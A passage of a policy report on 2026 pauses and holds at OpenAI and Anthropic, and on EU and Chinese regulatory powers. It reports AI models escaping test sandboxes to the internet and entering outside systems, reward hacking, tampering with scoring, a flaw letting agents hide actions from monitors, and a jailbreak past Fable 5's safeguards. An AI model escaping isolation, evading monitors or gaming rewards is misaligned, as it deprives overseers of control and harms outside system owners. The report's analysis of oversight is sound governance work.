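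The missing false-alarm rate determines whether the 30-minute rule can work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI runs 10,000 monitored jobs a day, one of which is dangerous, and that the monitor catches it. If the monitor also flags one safe job in 1,000, the teams receive about 11 pages a day, ten of them false. Clearing the false ones at up to half an hour each would take up to five hours. That is tiring but possible, and the rule would still be worthwhile because pausing one job disrupts little. If the monitor flags one safe job in 100, the teams receive about 100 false pages a day, which would take up to 50 hours to clear. They would either pause nearly everything or start dismissing alerts without looking closely, as the on-call staff could easily have done in June.

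An automatic stop avoids this exhaustion but shifts the burden to researchers, whose jobs end without anyone considering the alert. A published false-alarm rate for such a system would show how much work OpenAI was giving up for safety.

### The September halt

On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access during training. OpenAI contained the incident, then stopped RL training and internal use of its frontier models until 1 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dated the incident to 2 September. This is probably a misprint for the 20th, because OpenAI counted 11 days from the start of the pause to the restart, and the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) gave 20 September, based on OpenAI's report.

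The incident came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest RL run. OpenAI had spent August isolating risky work from the internet, so the error was evidence against its restart standards. Its monitoring worked, however. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, a Russian-language report, OpenAI said its monitor had detected the model's contact with an outside chatbot. That is a clear improvement on July, when Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI knew about it. The Insider gave no times for the alert or the human response, so its report doesn't show whether staff kept to the 30-minute rule.

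OpenAI responded to a much smaller event with a much wider hold than in June. The model had reached one outside service and done no reported damage, yet OpenAI stopped work on all its most capable models. This was a reasonable choice so soon after July. One model had found a gap in the isolation, and OpenAI could not know how many others could use that gap or similar ones until it checked.

OpenAI tested its research environments by having teams of AI agents try to break out of them. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown software flaws and configuration errors that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these, tightened its network restrictions and barred its frontier models from the internet during training. One of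 the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, and its developers have since released corrected versions.

OpenAI had better evidence for this restart than for the one in July, because it actively looked for escape routes instead of only repairing known flaws. According to the statement that The Tribune quoted, the tests had found no easy way for agents to get online without OpenAI's monitors noticing. But this does not rule out routes that take effort to find, or routes that the monitors would notice, so the restart rested partly on the belief that the monitors would catch whatever got out. OpenAI published the evidence on 23 October, three weeks after the restart, too late for anyone outside the company to influence the decision.

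While the training halt was in force, OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The *Wall Street Journal* reported this on 28 September, and Reuters summarised the report in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, and OpenAI withheld it on that basis, before any reported incident outside the company. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model, largely because it did stay within its scope. Evidence of good behaviour in one version evidently doesn't carry over to the next, so each version needs its own tests before a hold is lifted.

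### What the holds cost

OpenAI described the setback to its research as great but gave no overall figure. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) gives one measurement, based on the company's use of graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computing for AI.

The general shutdown on 20 July sharply reduced the computing used for RL training, because almost every team had to rebuild its work inside the restricted environment. The restrictions of 7 August applied only to Astra. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

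These percentages imply that Astra-class models used about a quarter of the computing in this kind of work before the restrictions and about a tenth afterward, while the total fell by only about 2%. The company lost time on one model but had few idle chips to pay for, because its researchers used the chips for other work.

A hold on a single model therefore sets a company back less than it appears to, which makes it easier to justify on uncertain evidence. It also improves safety less than it appears to, because if other models are also becoming more capable, the computing it frees helps them reach the same threshold sooner. OpenAI similarly suggested that debates about slowing AI should also cover what happens to the computing that controls free up. However, its data cover one week at one company, and a longer hold might leave researchers with less useful work to switch to.

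None of the holds has turned out to be a response to a false alarm. Most followed actual incidents, and after its uncertain warning about Astra, OpenAI itself designated Astra Critical. How much is lost by holding a model that proves harmless is therefore still unknown. The nearest estimate would come from the sessions and jobs that monitors stopped by mistake, but OpenAI has not published a count.

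Evidence of misses is easier to find. On 28 July, OpenAI reported a small number of cases in which its models had used exposed credentials on other services. By October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The two figures are not directly comparable because the later one came from a wider review, but OpenAI made its August restart decisions before that review was finished.

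### What outsiders checked

Two non-profits examined the July incident at OpenAI's invitation. METR (2026), which measures the abilities of AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of them, sent researchers to the company's offices from 29 to 31 July. OpenAI had planned only that visit, but it invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clarify how it had assembled the data. It invited them again on 15 and 16 August and gave them fuller records, because they had pointed out that the earlier set was incomplete. METR said this made the report much stronger.

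The researchers' published findings still had gaps. Redwood Research said it believed OpenAI had required the removal of important information, and that the two sides could not agree on how to describe it in the text. The researchers did not see OpenAI's own incident report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their remit. They reviewed why the models had behaved as they did, but did not test whether the new monitoring worked or whether it was safe to restart the largest training run. OpenAI restarted that run two days after the review appeared.

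On 9 September, the US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, citing reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing and that changes to Astra had made it harder to audit and more prone to deception. Redwood's account of the missing information supports part of the complaint about auditing restrictions, although the repeat visits show that OpenAI also widened the reviewers' access when they asked.

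On 22 October, METR and Redwood published findings from a separate pilot review they had done earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since repaired all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards on its public products, but they had not verified the repairs.

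That weakness matters for the restart of 1 October. OpenAI had accepted the risk that determined agents might still find a way out, because it expected its monitors to see them do it. The 30-minute rule, the replay of the July incident and Control Room's 35 seconds depend on the same assumption, since none of them helps with an action the monitors cannot see. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its board reviewed the work that followed the Hugging Face incident, but both belong to OpenAI. OpenAI could have set a more demanding condition for restarting by having METR or Redwood try to hide an agent's actions from the repaired monitors, and they already knew one way to do it.

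## Anthropic's holds and delays in 2026

OpenAI stopped work mostly after its models had misbehaved. In July 2026, Anthropic also stopped work after its models misbehaved, but it imposed several other delays when nothing had gone wrong. In June, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its newest models for more than two weeks.

In the table, an RL environment is a practice task and the software that scores a model's attempts at it. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text.

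| Dates | Trigger | What stopped | Step-down condition | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2026 | Strong hacking ability | General release of Mythos-class models | Stronger safeguards against hacking | About 4 months |
| April | Flawed RL environments were outpacing the checks on them | Changes to RL environments | Anthropic repaired and re-certified flawed environments | About a month |
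| April–early summer | Security staff thought the risks were outgrowing the defences | Most new product features | Each team met set exit criteria | Not published |
| 12 June–1 July | US export controls | All access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The government lifted the controls | 19 days |
| From 23 July | Models had entered real computer systems without permission | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Testers committed to new practices | Under 6 weeks |
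| After the same incidents | The same | Higher-risk RL environments | New monitoring, plus manual review for some | Several weeks, longer for some |
| November–January 2027 | None | Pretraining of the next model | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress by January | At least 6 weeks |
| Announced 30 November | Weak safeguards against misuse | General release of new frontier models | Better detection of misuse | Open |
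| Announced 30 November | Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier | Use of that model to improve its successors | 14 days pass | 14 days |

### Repairs in the spring

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, is the main account of what the company did in the spring. In February, during an RL run, staff noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding many disclaimers to win a reward meant for honesty. These were signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a saved copy. This was a sensible response to weak evidence, because a false alarm would have wasted only three days of training.

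By April, Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than it could check them. It had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its real reasoning. The company froze all changes to its environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults and reinstated those only after repairing them.

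Anthropic found that human reviewers had still left some flawed environments in training too long after wrongly dismissing its monitors' flags as false positives. The company said it was tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

Anthropic also kept its Mythos-class models from the general public until June. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reported Amodei's claim that the company first had them in February and "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Ordinary testing would have taken some of those months anyway, so the hold probably caused a shorter delay. By October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The hold therefore gave security teams with early access a head start of some months, but no lasting protection.

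### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals inside or outside the country from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time and saw no other way to comply, so it suspended access for everyone.

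According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. They had prompted Fable 5 past its safeguards, getting it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same work to less capable models. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tried, at least eight, could produce the same exploit. Judged by marginal risk, the report therefore gave little cause for concern.

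This account comes from a company defending its own product, and Anthropic does not give the government's side. Others could easily repeat the comparison, though, since it used models from three developers. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reported that Anthropic also complained nobody had shown it evidence of a broad jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request.

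The government restricted the models first and left Anthropic to argue for restoring them. A short stop was reasonable when someone had just got past the safeguards on one of the strongest models in the world at hacking. But this stop affected every customer, and a comparison with weaker models should take days, not weeks. Anthropic does not describe any standard it had to meet to end the controls.

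Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and sends the request to a weaker model. The government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and users got Fable 5 back the next day. Although Anthropic considered the warning almost empty, some of the disruption outlasted the suspension because the new filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding.

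Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how much effort those attacks need and how easily others could discover the technique. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first measure. The scale would be most useful if governments also agreed which scores justify repairing a filter and which justify withdrawing a model. In June, the government had no agreed standard for choosing between these two responses.

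### The holds after the July incidents

OpenAI's account of its agents' escape prompted Anthropic to review its own past tests. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were running without their safeguards against hacking so that testers could measure their full ability. They had been told they had no internet access, but an outside company's test environment had a connection that should have been closed. Anthropic suspects the models explained away signs that the systems were real.

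Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models from 23 July and briefly paused its own. Before a restart, it asked testers to commit to the following:

- isolate the test from the internet by default, and check the isolation before every test
- have the model try to escape first, under close supervision
- confirm that somebody could in principle solve each task
- state the limits as instructions
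- monitor each run and end any that breaks the limits

These conditions address specific failures. "Do not access the internet" still makes sense to a model that finds an open connection, but "you have no internet access" becomes false, and the model has to interpret it. Impossible tasks had also led OpenAI's agents to look for answers elsewhere.

Isolation alone would not have been enough. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in a test that deliberately gave it access. Only clear limits and monitoring help when a model has been given such access.

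The higher-risk RL environments stayed on hold for several weeks while Anthropic built a monitor for them, designed so that training would not reward the model for evading it. By 31 August, most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for human review and others for an updated monitor. Anthropic was clearing environments separately, as OpenAI had done with its paused work. Anthropic did not publish the dates of the pause or the number of environments involved, so outsiders cannot tell how much training the pause stopped. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, judged that the pause seemed smaller than OpenAI's two-week pause. It also pointed out that Anthropic had reported no compromise of systems outside its test environments, which is a weaker claim than reporting no attempts to escape.

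Anthropic had some evidence that flawed training environments are dangerous in themselves. It trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating, then put the model in simulated versions of that summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it tampered with its own scoring. None of the publicly available models Anthropic tested in the same simulations misbehaved to that degree. This result is a good reason to pause suspect environments instead of all training. It is weaker evidence about what caused the July incidents, because Anthropic chose the 80 environments for their flaws.

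### The August disagreement

On 14 August, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the report's safeguards. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called this a bit of a role reversal, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious company in public.

Anthropic reasoned that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might make a pause necessary. Altman's reason was that OpenAI had always promised to act if its models' abilities were outrunning its safety work, and he said its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI also required its strictest security for all hacking-related work, whether or not it involved Astra.

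OpenAI paused work that lacked the safeguards it considered necessary, and Anthropic said it could continue because it already had them. Both companies were applying the rule that work stops when the safeguards are missing, so the question was whether Anthropic's safeguards were good enough.

Anthropic had good evidence for some of its claims. The July incidents happened in other organisations' test environments, and its review of its own recent tests found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's isolation to reach outside systems. But its conclusion held only if the safeguards were followed, and the July incidents had shown that work could fall outside them. In the July tests, Anthropic relied largely on a single layer of defence and generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

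Anthropic was also holding back some of its own training. Its pause in higher-risk RL environments was almost certainly in force on 14 August, but outsiders learned of it more than two weeks later, when Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that Anthropic had now paused training, as OpenAI had. Until then, the public was comparing the two companies as if only OpenAI had paused.

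In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. That weakens any argument based on how its models are expected to behave. It doesn't refute the August argument, which relied on safeguards that catch bad behaviour, but it makes that argument depend more on those safeguards. OpenAI's experience is also inconclusive. One of its models gained internet access in September, after the pause and the new controls, so pausing was evidently not sufficient, but nobody can observe whether more would have gone wrong without it.

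Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not delaying for a fixed period. On that view, Anthropic could be right not to pause in August only if someone could verify that it met the standard. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that the strength of both companies' efforts would depend on market pressure and how hard it is to verify alignment internally.

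### The measures of 30 November

Anthropic's next steps were voluntary, and it announced them in Amodei's second essay on pacing. It moved pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The delay was meant to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment" (quoted in Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). More than 100 technical staff were moving from the teams that build and run models to safety projects. Mynavi News, a Japanese outlet, reported that small-scale research continued and that Anthropic now required tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

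Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the delay. According to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, he credited it with helping Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, although that total isn't broken down by severity. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying he would extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", which leaves the standard to the company's own judgement.

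Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Global News and Scripps News reported, and delayed the full internal deployment of one. Models already on sale stayed available. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* attributed the pause to safeguards too weak to prevent misuse. New models stay unreleased until Anthropic is satisfied that it has gotten better at detecting misuse, whereas pretraining starts in January unless Anthropic is dissatisfied.

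Unlike these measures, the 14-day wait applies even without any sign of danger. Lotz (2026) described it in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* as an experiment that applies to each model that "advances the frontier". For 14 days after training, staff may not use the model in research to make future models more capable. They may use it for safety and security research if Anthropic has confirmed it is safe to use internally. The wait is meant to give people time to study a model before it helps build the next one, and so to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

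WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported a recent reason for concern, METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI.

Because the wait applies to every such model, it also covers dangerous ones that pass their tests. But 14 days is short. If Anthropic trained a frontier-advancing model every four months (an invented figure), the wait would cover about 12% of the cycle. Researchers could keep using the previous model throughout, so they would lose only the new model's advantage over it. Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days and says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait.

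The wait also ends on a set date, whether or not anyone has learned anything. Anthropic's checks missed the misalignment behind the July incidents, and two more weeks of similar checks might miss the next case too. The exemption for safety work also has a weakness, because Anthropic must decide that a model is safe enough for that work before the study period ends.

### Defending a delay when nobody finds a danger

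A hold after an incident is easier to defend than a planned delay if no danger turns up. Claude models had entered other people's systems in July, so the hold would have been a fair response even if the investigation had found nothing else wrong, and Anthropic could lift it after repairing what had failed. No such incident prompted the six-week pretraining delay. If the next model proves harmless, critics can say the delay achieved nothing, and Amodei has called those six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

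Anthropic can still defend the planned delay by what it did with the time, such as the security repairs. It never claimed that the model was dangerous, so a harmless model would not prove it wrong, and the delay should do less damage to the credibility of later warnings. The delay also came at a convenient time, before the run had begun. Anthropic cannot defend the June suspension in these ways. The suspension rested on a specific warning that anyone could check, and Anthropic's checks found almost nothing to support it.

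Critics who want more caution object that all these decisions remain Anthropic's. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the summer's slowdowns were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions. The November delay fits his description of ad hoc decisions, since Anthropic announced it with no published trigger. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) noted that by then the company faced growing criticism from an AI safety community it had once counted as its closest ally.

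Amodei promised to stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had criticised the company's weakened pause pledge, saw a deeper problem with this promise. He replied that Amodei had not explained why he believes it can be done, or how he would find out if he were wrong. Mowshowitz is right that the promise is weak without this. It makes a complete stop the strongest of Anthropic's graduated responses, but doesn't specify what evidence would trigger it.

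Other critics see a commercial motive. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article on the partisan site Freedom Bunker, quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, arguing that rules of the kind Amodei proposes let established companies shut out their rivals. His complaint is more about legislation than the delay. The share price seems to offer more direct evidence. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, 11 days after their stock market debut, and they should have fallen if investors had expected the delay to be ruinous.

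But Amodei also wrote that Claude had sped up Anthropic's in-house software development, and Mynavi News linked that passage to same-day falls in the shares of Salesforce, Adobe and Workday. Investors may have been buying Anthropic for that reason. The hold on new releases is harder to explain as a sales tactic, since Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. A company can still present an ordinary delay as a safety measure, and the best check is to see where the staff and computing went. METR had begun assessing Anthropic's safety practices in October and would be well placed to report on this before pretraining starts in January.

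## Government powers in the European Union and China

When US export controls led Anthropic to switch off its newest models in June 2026, nobody had published a standard it could meet to restore them. The European Union and China have put more of the procedure in writing. The EU's AI Act lets regulators take a series of steps against the developer of a general-purpose model, from asking questions to ordering the model off the market. So far the EU has used only the mildest step. China has extended its emergency system for earthquakes and epidemics to cover AI. It also checks models before they reach the public, but these checks do little to address catastrophic risks.

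### The steps in the AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are, as The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* explains. The table lists the steps the Commission can take, roughly in order of severity, based on the European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93* and the Act's Article 101 on fines. A systemic risk here means a risk of large-scale harm across the EU from one of the most capable models.

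| Step | Article | What the Commission needs first | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 91 | A need to check whether the developer is complying | Answer by the deadline, or ask for more time |
| Evaluation of the model | 92 | Too little information from the first step, or a systemic risk to investigate | Object to an outside expert who lacks independence |
| Structured dialogue and binding commitments | 91–93 | Nothing for the dialogue; an offer from the developer for the commitments | Propose its own safeguards |
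| Request for mitigation | 93(1)(b) | An evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk | Use its general procedural rights under Article 94 |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | 93(1)(c) | A judgement that the measure is necessary and appropriate | Use its general procedural rights under Article 94 |
| Fine | 101 | A finding that the developer broke the rules or defied an earlier step, deliberately or through negligence | Reply to the preliminary findings, with at least 21 days to do so |

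The Commission can ask developers for information without evidence of danger. It can request the documents they must already keep, or anything else it needs to check compliance, as long as it states its purpose and a deadline. A developer that refuses to answer, or gives misleading answers, risks a fine for that alone.

The AI Office can conduct an evaluation only if a developer's documents leave the developer's compliance in doubt, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a formal alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Such an alert is the clearest way under the Act for an uncertain warning to lead to an evaluation, because the panel only needs reason to suspect a concrete risk. The AI Office must consult a board of member states' representatives before it starts an evaluation.

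The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request access for evaluators to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, up to the full access of the developer's own employees. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logs of what the evaluators do. These powers would fix a weakness in the summer's reviews at OpenAI, which METR and Redwood Research carried out by invitation, getting fuller records only after they pointed out that the first set was incomplete. When it appoints outside experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they had with the developer in the previous 12 months, so the people who know a company's systems best may find it hardest to qualify.

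The Commission can open a structured dialogue before making any of these requests. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers safeguards during a dialogue about measures, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Both sides then know which safeguards will end the matter, without having to prove how dangerous the model is.

Article 93 is oddly less specific about the evidence needed for the most severe measures than for a milder one. The Commission can request mitigation only after an evaluation has raised serious concern, but to restrict or withdraw a model, the article requires only that the step be necessary and appropriate. This loose wording would let the Commission skip intermediate steps in an emergency, as any usable graduated system must, but it gives developers little idea of what would get a model withdrawn. A recall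 would also do little about a model whose weights are already public.

In an emergency, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. The implementing regulation, in force since 10 August according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, allows urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission must also find, on first examination (prima facie), that the developer has broken the AI Act. The evidence can therefore be uncertain, but it must be evidence of a violation. If a model looked dangerous but its developer seemed to have followed every rule, the Commission would have to argue that the developer had assessed or reduced the risk inadequately.

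Fines can reach €15 million, or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for companies with a turnover above €500 million, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Developers have their most detailed rights of reply at this step. They can answer the Commission's preliminary findings in up to 50 pages plus annexes, and they can see every document the findings mention, with confidential parts removed. Their outside lawyers and technical experts can see most of the rest of the file unredacted, but may not share it with the developer. For the other measures, developers have the procedural rights that an article of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation gives companies, according to *Article 94* in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's edition of the AI Act.

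### How far the Commission has gone

By early December 2026, four months after its powers began, the Commission had publicly taken only the first step. It sent its first requests to more than 30 developers of general-purpose models, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*.

In response to the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, called a meeting of the scientific panel on 9 October. On the panel's advice, the AI Office asked both companies more pointed questions about security, outside testing and how they monitor their models in use, as Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary explanations insufficient, according to ITHome's mid-October report *OpenAI 和 Anthropic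 被欧盟调查，若认定违反 AI 法案最高罚全球 3% 营业额*.

The Commission sent both companies another set of questions on 6 November. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission still had no overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She said the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

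The Commission may next open formal proceedings against both companies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it planned to do so in December or January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

All of this came too late to affect the companies' decisions. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run on 28 August, and had also begun and ended its September halt before the Commission asked its detailed questions. The AI Office is small for the job. Before the enforcement powers began, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that only 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

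A dispute over the Act's scope could matter more than the delay. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources argued instead that the Act exempts research, but that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during that research.

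On the official's reading, the escape itself is the trigger, so the Commission could punish a developer afterwards for weak isolation but could not order it to pause a training run that only looked dangerous. The restrictions, withdrawals and recalls in Article 93 also apply to models that a developer offers to others, whereas much of the danger in 2026 arose inside the companies, before release.

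If the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic prove unnecessary, the companies will have lost little more than some staff time. Formal proceedings would be harder to reverse, and Bloomberg noted that they could raise tensions with the United States, whose president has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

### Reporting as the lowest rung

The Act's stronger measures depend on the Commission learning that something has gone wrong. An incident report can prompt a request for information, a poor answer can justify an evaluation, and the evaluation can raise the serious concern required before the Commission requests mitigation. The Commission may never take these steps if it doesn't receive the first report.

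The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, sets deadlines for reporting incidents. Developers have two days to report an incident that causes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026), which compares the EU, US states and China, explains that other kinds of harm have their own deadlines. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the requirements of the EU AI Act. Reporting an incident does not count as admitting wrongdoing, which removes one reason not to report.

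The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, only proposals for one, but two states have set deadlines for reporting safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours from 1 January 2027. It allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, three times California's maximum.

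Shorter reporting deadlines would not have helped in July. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, and OpenAI disclosed it publicly a day after linking it to its own agents. The better opportunity to intervene came on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff saw agents probing the network and let the test continue. These rules probably did not require a report at that point, because the agents had not yet harmed anybody.

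In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, a study from Arcadia Impact's AI governance taskforce, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) criticise the AI Act and SB 53 for mostly requiring harm to have occurred before a developer must report. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The only reporting trigger they found that does not require confirmed harm is SB 53's provision on models that deceive their developer to get around its controls.

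Developers often can't see the harm their models cause. If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer may detect the theft but not the attack that follows, which happens on somebody else's computers. Gomez and colleagues argue that developers hold nearly all the early evidence and have the least incentive to report it. This is a good argument for making reports compulsory and for tying them to events the developer can see, such as the theft.

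The rules also do not cover harms that build up slowly. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. No single conversation would count as a serious incident, and a rule triggered by the total would always be in force. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect a certain amount of fraud and raise an alarm when losses exceed a set limit. If the share of ChatGPT users at risk rose from 0.07% to 0.1%, for example, about 200,000 more people a week would be affected, and OpenAI would have to report the rise. This approach would first need agreed definitions, because each developer now measures such harms in its own way and could choose a baseline that makes its results look better.

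The Commission can also get information from sources other than a model's developer. The AI Office has opened channels for public complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on another developer's model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. An employee who thought the June alert justified a stop could use the whistleblower channel if the alert pointed to a possible violation of the Act.

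### China's emergency system

China's Emergency Response Law covers emergencies in general and, as Zhang and colleagues describe, divides the work into four phases. Governments first try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, then watch for signs of one and issue warnings. Once an emergency begins, they rescue people and limit the harm, and afterwards they rebuild and learn from what happened. The law grades natural disasters, accidents and public health emergencies at four levels, from ordinary to especially serious. Early warnings are blue, yellow, orange or red, with red the most urgent. In February 2025, the national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area that needs monitoring.

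In September 2025, a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. Zhang and colleagues define AI catastrophe as at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which matches the top level of China's plan for natural disasters.

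Severity levels suit events that have already happened. They are of little use for a model that has harmed nobody but might, because they measure the size of the harm, not the strength of the evidence. The coloured warnings are closer to a response ladder because governments issue them before an emergency. But they require a forecast, and AI has no equivalent of the instruments that detect earthquakes.

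China's firmest control over AI comes before release. Since 2023, developers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof, whereas in the EU a model can go on sale without the Commission's approval. But most of the assessment concerns matters other than catastrophe, such as whether a model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination and is reasonably reliable. An early draft of the technical standard, from February 2024, also told developers to pay attention to long-term risks such as AI that copies itself or helps to make biological weapons.

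Zhang and colleagues propose to fill the first two phases with safety frameworks like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, an idea they first circulated in 2025 as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*. In the prevention phase, a developer would set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and commit to safeguards for each. In the warning phase, it would test its models regularly to see whether they were approaching a threshold. Regulators would register a model only if its developer had such a framework and the model had passed tests for catastrophic risk. The framework would have to include several thresholds above the model's current abilities, so that safeguards were planned before they were needed.

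In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a voluntary framework that Chinese developers can use as a template for graduated responses. It sets yellow lines and red lines for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. When a model approaches a yellow line, the developer adds protection and oversight before going further. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or release.

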